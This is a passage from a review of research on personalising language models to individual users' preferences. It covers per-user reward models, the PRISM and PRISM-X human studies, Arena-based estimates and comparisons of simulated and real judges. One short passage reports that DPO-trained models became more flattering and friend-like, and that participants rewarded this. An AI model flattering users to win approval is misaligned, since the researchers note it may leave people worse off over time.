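where μ is the average quality of the drafts, σ is their spread, N is their number, and c is a constant of about √2. The correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality is ρ. If σ is 0.05 and N is 30, perfect selection adds about 0.13 to the ROUGE score, while a reward model with a correlation of 0.2 adds only 0.026.

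Averaged over the five tasks, the effective correlation was 0.20 for the pooled reward model and 0.19 for ordinary reward models trained on one user each, so personalisation alone did not help. There were two reasons. Some personal models gave every draft nearly the same score, including those for a quarter of users on product reviews. Both kinds of model also tended to rank worse drafts higher on many prompts. On paper titles, scores correlated negatively with quality for 46% of prompts with the pooled model and 37% with the personal models.

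Zhang and He improved the personal models by having them predict a variance as well as a score. When a text's quality is hard to predict, the model can raise the variance, which reduces that text's influence on training. The effective correlation rose to 0.61, and selection achieved between 51% and 84% of the possible gain. None of the five selection methods compared is a pooled model that also predicts a variance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on having one model per user. The method also needs a lot of data from each person, and the test users for each task were the 20 or 30 with the longest histories.

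Two methods thus still do better than a pooled reward model when researchers compare the resulting text: putting relevant examples in the prompt of a large enough language model, and Zhang and He's improved personal models. Both results rest mainly on measuring how much the text overlaps with what users wrote. In both comparisons, the pooled reward model only steered or selected a frozen model's text, whereas in full RLHF it would have trained the policy. P-GenRM has the best evidence of predicting real users' choices better than a pooled model, but nobody has yet compared policies trained with the two.

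## What happens with real users: PRISM, PRISM-X and studies of 2026

Much of the evidence that personalised methods beat pooled DPO and pooled reward models comes from simulated users. In a blind comparison in 2025, 530 real people preferred P-DPO to pooled DPO only 51% of the time. Studies from 2026 help explain the small margin, though one predicts a much larger gain from knowing the user.

### PRISM and its question about creativity

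Many of the experiments above drew on PRISM's profiles or choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed the 1,500 participants before they talked to any model. Participants used a slider to rate how important it was to them that a model is factually accurate, is safe, reflects their own values and "produces responses that are creative and inspiring", among other qualities.

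Participants then held about six conversations each: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After the conversation, participants said how important each quality had been in choosing their favourite answer.

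PRISM therefore contains both stated and revealed preferences, but it is a weak test of creative writing. Two thirds of the planned conversations concerned values or controversies, and Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words. Most participants considered accuracy and helpfulness important, but opinions varied widely on how much creativity mattered.

### What people said and what they rewarded

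*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two kinds of preference for 1,396 of the participants, who had rated 29,347 answers to their opening prompts. The table shows the average importance of each quality.

| Quality | Stated beforehand | As a reason for actual choices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 69.8 | 62.1 | −7.7 |
| Range of viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | −10.0 |
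| Factual accuracy | 88.7 | 79.4 | −9.3 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 | −8.4 |
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 | −7.0 |
| Good writing | 86.8 | 82.6 | −4.2 |
| The participant's values | 54.2 | 67.0 | +12.8 |

Creativity was the least important reason for choosing an answer. It fell by 7.7 points, but four other qualities fell by 7 to 10 points, so the fall doesn't show that people had exaggerated their taste for creativity. A short answer about immigration or religion may also give a model little room to be creative.

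A more direct test is whether people who care more about a quality give higher ratings to answers that have more of it. Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text. For creativity, they used lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text. On average across the seven qualities, these measures showed no clear link between priorities and ratings.

The link appeared when Chen and colleagues used people's perceptions instead of text measures. They calculated how creative, accurate or safe other participants had found each model's answers. People who valued a quality gave higher ratings to models known for it. Each standard deviation of extra priority raised the weight on a quality by 0.93 rating points on average, compared with 0.08 for the text measures. When the researchers mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing people's priority for one with models' reputation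 for another, the average effect fell to about zero. People's stated priorities therefore contain real information, but counting different words doesn't capture what they mean by "creative".

Answer length had the largest effect on ratings of any measured feature, although the survey hadn't mentioned it. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer than average received 5.6 more points. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight, even in later conversations. Chen and colleagues found no detectable link between participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities and the weight they gave length. Asking "Do you want shorter answers?" may therefore be more useful than asking how much someone values creativity.

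### What six conversations reveal about a person

To test whether any of this helps with prediction, Chen and colleagues started with a pooled model that correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of unseen answers, then added different kinds of information about the participant.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
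| Add the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Add weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with the text measures | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Written feedback was the only personal addition with a 95% confidence interval above zero, and with 12 comparisons even that result could be due to chance. A better pooled model gained more than eight times as much.

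Yet the participants did differ in how strongly they preferred longer answers. Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes between one person's conversations. The average weight on length was 0.23, measured in standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% prefer shorter answers.

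It is hard to tell where any one person lies in that range. The median participant had only six conversations, with about four rated answers to each opening prompt, and many things besides length affected those ratings. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of that person's conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

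Such a low correlation can occur even when people have lasting differences. When Chen and colleagues simulated participants with lasting differences of the estimated size and the same short histories, the correlation for length was still only 0.044. A standard formula for the reliability of repeated measurements implies that, if three conversations give a correlation of 0.044, it would take about 65 conversations, or some 240 rated answers, before half the variation in the estimates reflected real differences between people. This is a rough figure for length, the feature on which people differed most.

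There are two reasons for caution about these lasting differences. A method with fewer statistical assumptions gave a range for length that included zero. Also, for most features, a person's weights varied between conversations at least as much as the lasting weights varied between people.

### PRISM-X: 530 people compare four models

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited PRISM's participants back nearly two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each compared four models:

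- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with only Meta's general training.
- **Pooled DPO:** the base model trained with ordinary DPO on all participants' PRISM ratings.
- **P-DPO:** the base model trained on the same ratings, with ten learned vectors for each participant.
- **Prompting:** the 8B model or its 70B version, with a description of the participant in the prompt. Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others added GPT-4o's summary of the participant's wishes, conversations and ratings.

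Kirk and colleagues used the version of P-DPO in which each user's vectors are a weighted mix of shared vectors. The study didn't include reward-model RLHF.

Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw an answer from each of the four models and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four side by side for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. They did this once for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and once for emotional wellbeing, a subject absent from the training data. They also said how much they would pay for each model, but did not actually pay.

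| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with base | Weekly price, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled DPO | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompting | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The next table gives win rates estimated from the rankings after the full conversations. Each figure is the chance that a participant preferred the model on the left.

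| | Against pooled DPO | Against base | Against prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Pooled DPO | – | 58% | 64% |
| Base | – | – | 57% |

The 95% confidence interval for P-DPO's 51% runs from 49% to 53%. On the finer rating scale, P-DPO beat pooled DPO by a statistically significant 1.5 points. Pooled DPO achieved three quarters of P-DPO's gain over the base model. Participants never saw answers that P-DPO had written with another user's vectors, so some of its 1.5-point advantage could come from other differences between the two training methods.

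Li and colleagues reported higher win rates for P-DPO on the same dataset, 62% to 66%, but their test was small and GPT-4o judged the responses in place of the participants. Using simulated judges may have exaggerated the benefit.

### Longer and more flattering answers

Both DPO models learned, in part, to write longer answers. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for prompting. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose an answer by 1.57. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, pooled DPO lost much of its advantage over the base model, and prompting lost much of its disadvantage. P-DPO still had a significant advantage over the base model, which they take as a sign that its vectors capture more than a preference for long answers.

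GPT-5.4 also scored the DPO models as more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants favoured both traits, even after adjustment for length. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may like such behaviour in a short test but be worse off for it over months of use.

The poor result for prompting applies to two open models and simple, untuned prompts. Putting examples of a user's past choices in the prompt had worked much better in the Pref-LaMP experiments.

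Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled DPO did so well partly because the prompt reveals something about the user. If people who ask about religious duties tend to want respectful, detailed answers, and people who ask about celebrity gossip want short, joking ones, a pooled model can learn both patterns without knowing who is asking. Many preferences may also be widely shared.

The delay between training and testing is a less likely explanation. When participants saw what they had written about their preferences in 2023, 92% agreed that it still described them. However, they might now rate the same answers differently.

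### The predicted 65% win rate

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, give a much higher estimate of what knowing the user is worth. They used about 128,000 votes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where people can also reject both answers. In simplified form, the utility of an answer to user u is

V = w_u · x − a_u · L(s) + δ_m

Here x is a list of features such as length, tables, emoji and links, and w_u contains the user's weights on them. L(s) is the loss when the accuracy score s, given by the language model GLM 5.2, is below 10, and a_u is how much the user cares about accuracy. The last term, δ_m, is the remaining appeal of the model that wrote the answer. In the full version, the weights also depend on the prompt.

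Arena rarely links votes from the same person, so Fradkin and colleagues couldn't estimate any individual's weights. Instead, they estimated how the weights vary across the population, and the option to reject both answers helps them do so. Suppose an answer without a table has a utility of 1, rejecting both has a utility of 0, and a table adds 2 for half of users and subtracts 2 for the rest. When both answers contain tables, users who like tables reject both 2% of the time and users who dislike them 58%, for an average of 30%. If nobody cared about tables, the figure would be 16%. The extra rejections are a sign of divided tastes, even though each user votes only once.

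By this method, 42% of users prefer answers without tables and 46% dislike emoji. About 9% prefer shorter answers, which is close to the share implied by PRISM's ratings.

Fradkin and colleagues then drew imaginary users from the estimated distribution and calculated which of ten models' answers each user would like best. The table gives predicted win rates against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

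| What the system does | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten answers for the average user | 54% |
| Picks the best of ten answers, knowing the user's exact tastes | 65% |
| Picks the best of ten answers, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Picks a model before it answers, using the prompt and 40 choices | 54% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro the user's exact tastes in the prompt | 68% |

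The last row comes from a smaller test with 100 prompts. In that test, stating preferences in the prompt did about as well as picking with exact tastes, which won 65%. Much of the prompted model's gain came from adding links, which raise the utility whether or not they work. If links had no value, the prompted model would win 61% and picking would win 64%.

This test also had Gemini follow instructions written for a different user, a control missing from the FSPO and PReF user studies. With those instructions, the average gain disappeared. But the users were simulated, so the control shows only that the instructions matched the estimated utilities.

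### Why the prediction exceeds the PRISM-X result

Fradkin and colleagues predict that the system that knows the user's tastes directly would win 62% of the time against the one that serves the average user. This is the closest equivalent to comparing P-DPO with pooled DPO, where P-DPO won 51% of the time.

The Arena study used the same utility formula to choose each answer and to predict whether the user would like it, and no person voted on the choices. If the formula leaves out something people care about, the predicted win rate doesn't fall. Similarly, a reward model tends to give high scores to text it was used to guide.

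The prediction also treats all the estimated variation as lasting differences between users. But someone may like tables when comparing phones and dislike them when discussing a bereavement. With one vote per person, this looks the same as two people with opposite tastes. The PRISM ratings suggest that such changes are common, so part of the 62% probably depends on tastes that don't last from one conversation to the next. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these changes from lasting differences between users.

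The available answers also differed more in the Arena study than in PRISM-X, and knowing the user can't help much if the answers are nearly alike. In the Arena study, the system chose among ten different models, and answers in the Arena data averaged 800 tokens and often had elaborate formatting. PRISM-X compared two versions of one small model whose first answers were about 60 words long.

P-DPO also had to learn from a few old conversations per person. The Arena simulation closed 29% of the gap between using average tastes and using each user's exact tastes after ten choices, and 58% after 40, but its users had fixed tastes and the system was given the distribution of tastes in advance. The 62% is therefore an estimate of what a system could achieve with perfect knowledge of users' tastes and varied answers to choose from, while the 51% is what one method achieved with little data and similar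 answers.

### When someone else judges for the user

Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o playing each participant from their profile. GPT-4o ranked the four models in the same order as people did when it held its own conversations, but it put pooled DPO ahead of P-DPO when it read the participants' conversations. Simulated users could thus detect the large differences between models, but were unreliable on the small difference between pooled DPO and P-DPO, which is the one that matters for personalisation.

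They did worse at predicting individuals. After reading the real conversations, GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Using its own conversations, it identified the favourite 32% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The order in which the models were listed also strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while people showed only a slight preference for one position.

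In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that language models also overestimate how much personalisation improves an answer. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote one ordinary answer and one that used facts about a real user. Three human judges rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the ordinary ones. Even the best models' personalised answers scored only slightly above neutral, and every language model used as a judge gave higher average ratings than people did.

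The strongest of these automatic judges had a correlation of about 0.37 with human ratings, and reward models trained on the ratings reached about 0.3. The human judges' correlation with each other was only 0.33, so it may be hard to do much better. Because the human judges weren't the users whose facts appeared in the answers, they could tell whether an answer used those facts sensibly, but not whether the user would have enjoyed it.

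Part of the problem was that the models used too many of the facts they had about a user. People rated about 20% of these facts as relevant to a new prompt, while the models rated 40% to 60% as relevant. One small model classified "the user is creative" as a fact that should change its answer to a simple factual question. After Zhang and colleagues trained this model on human judgements, it left such facts out more often.

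Testing with simulated users can also change which method seems to work. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two ways of learning a writing style from a user's edits. Both beat an unpersonalised system after one edit when GPT-4o played the user. With 30 real people, only one method improved over the session, and that improvement may have been an artefact, because people in that group mostly deleted sentences.

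### Are tastes too similar, or histories too short?

The small gains on PRISM could mean that people want much the same from a chatbot. Pooled DPO's strong results with real users are consistent with this, as is the finding that a better pooled model helped more than any personal information. Even where people differ, they often differ only in degree. If 91% of users prefer longer answers, learning how strongly each one prefers them will seldom change the prediction of which of two answers they will choose. This doesn't show up in tests on simulated users with opposite tastes, because every difference between those users reverses the choice.

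The other reading is that people differ in ways that matter, but six conversations are too few to show how. The lasting differences in how much weight people give to length support this reading, and so does the simulation, in which real differences of that size were almost impossible to recover from such short histories. If short histories were the main problem, predictions should improve as histories grow. In Chen and colleagues' data, knowing which models a person had liked before added 0.32 points of accuracy once there were at least five earlier conversations. But the confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.79, and they found no clear upward trend with longer histories.

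For short answers in ordinary chat, both explanations probably apply. People reward many of the same things, and their remaining differences are hard to learn from a handful of ratings. P-GenRM outperformed a pooled model on PRISM, which suggests that a better method can learn somewhat more from the same histories, at least for users and questions selected as suitable for personalisation.

Creative writing may be different. Readers in LiteraryTaste agreed only slightly more than chance about which passages they preferred, so there should be more for a personalised model to learn. PRISM can't confirm this because its text measure for creativity, lexical diversity, is crude, especially in answers of about 50 words. Lexical diversity wasn't among the features on which PRISM participants differed most.
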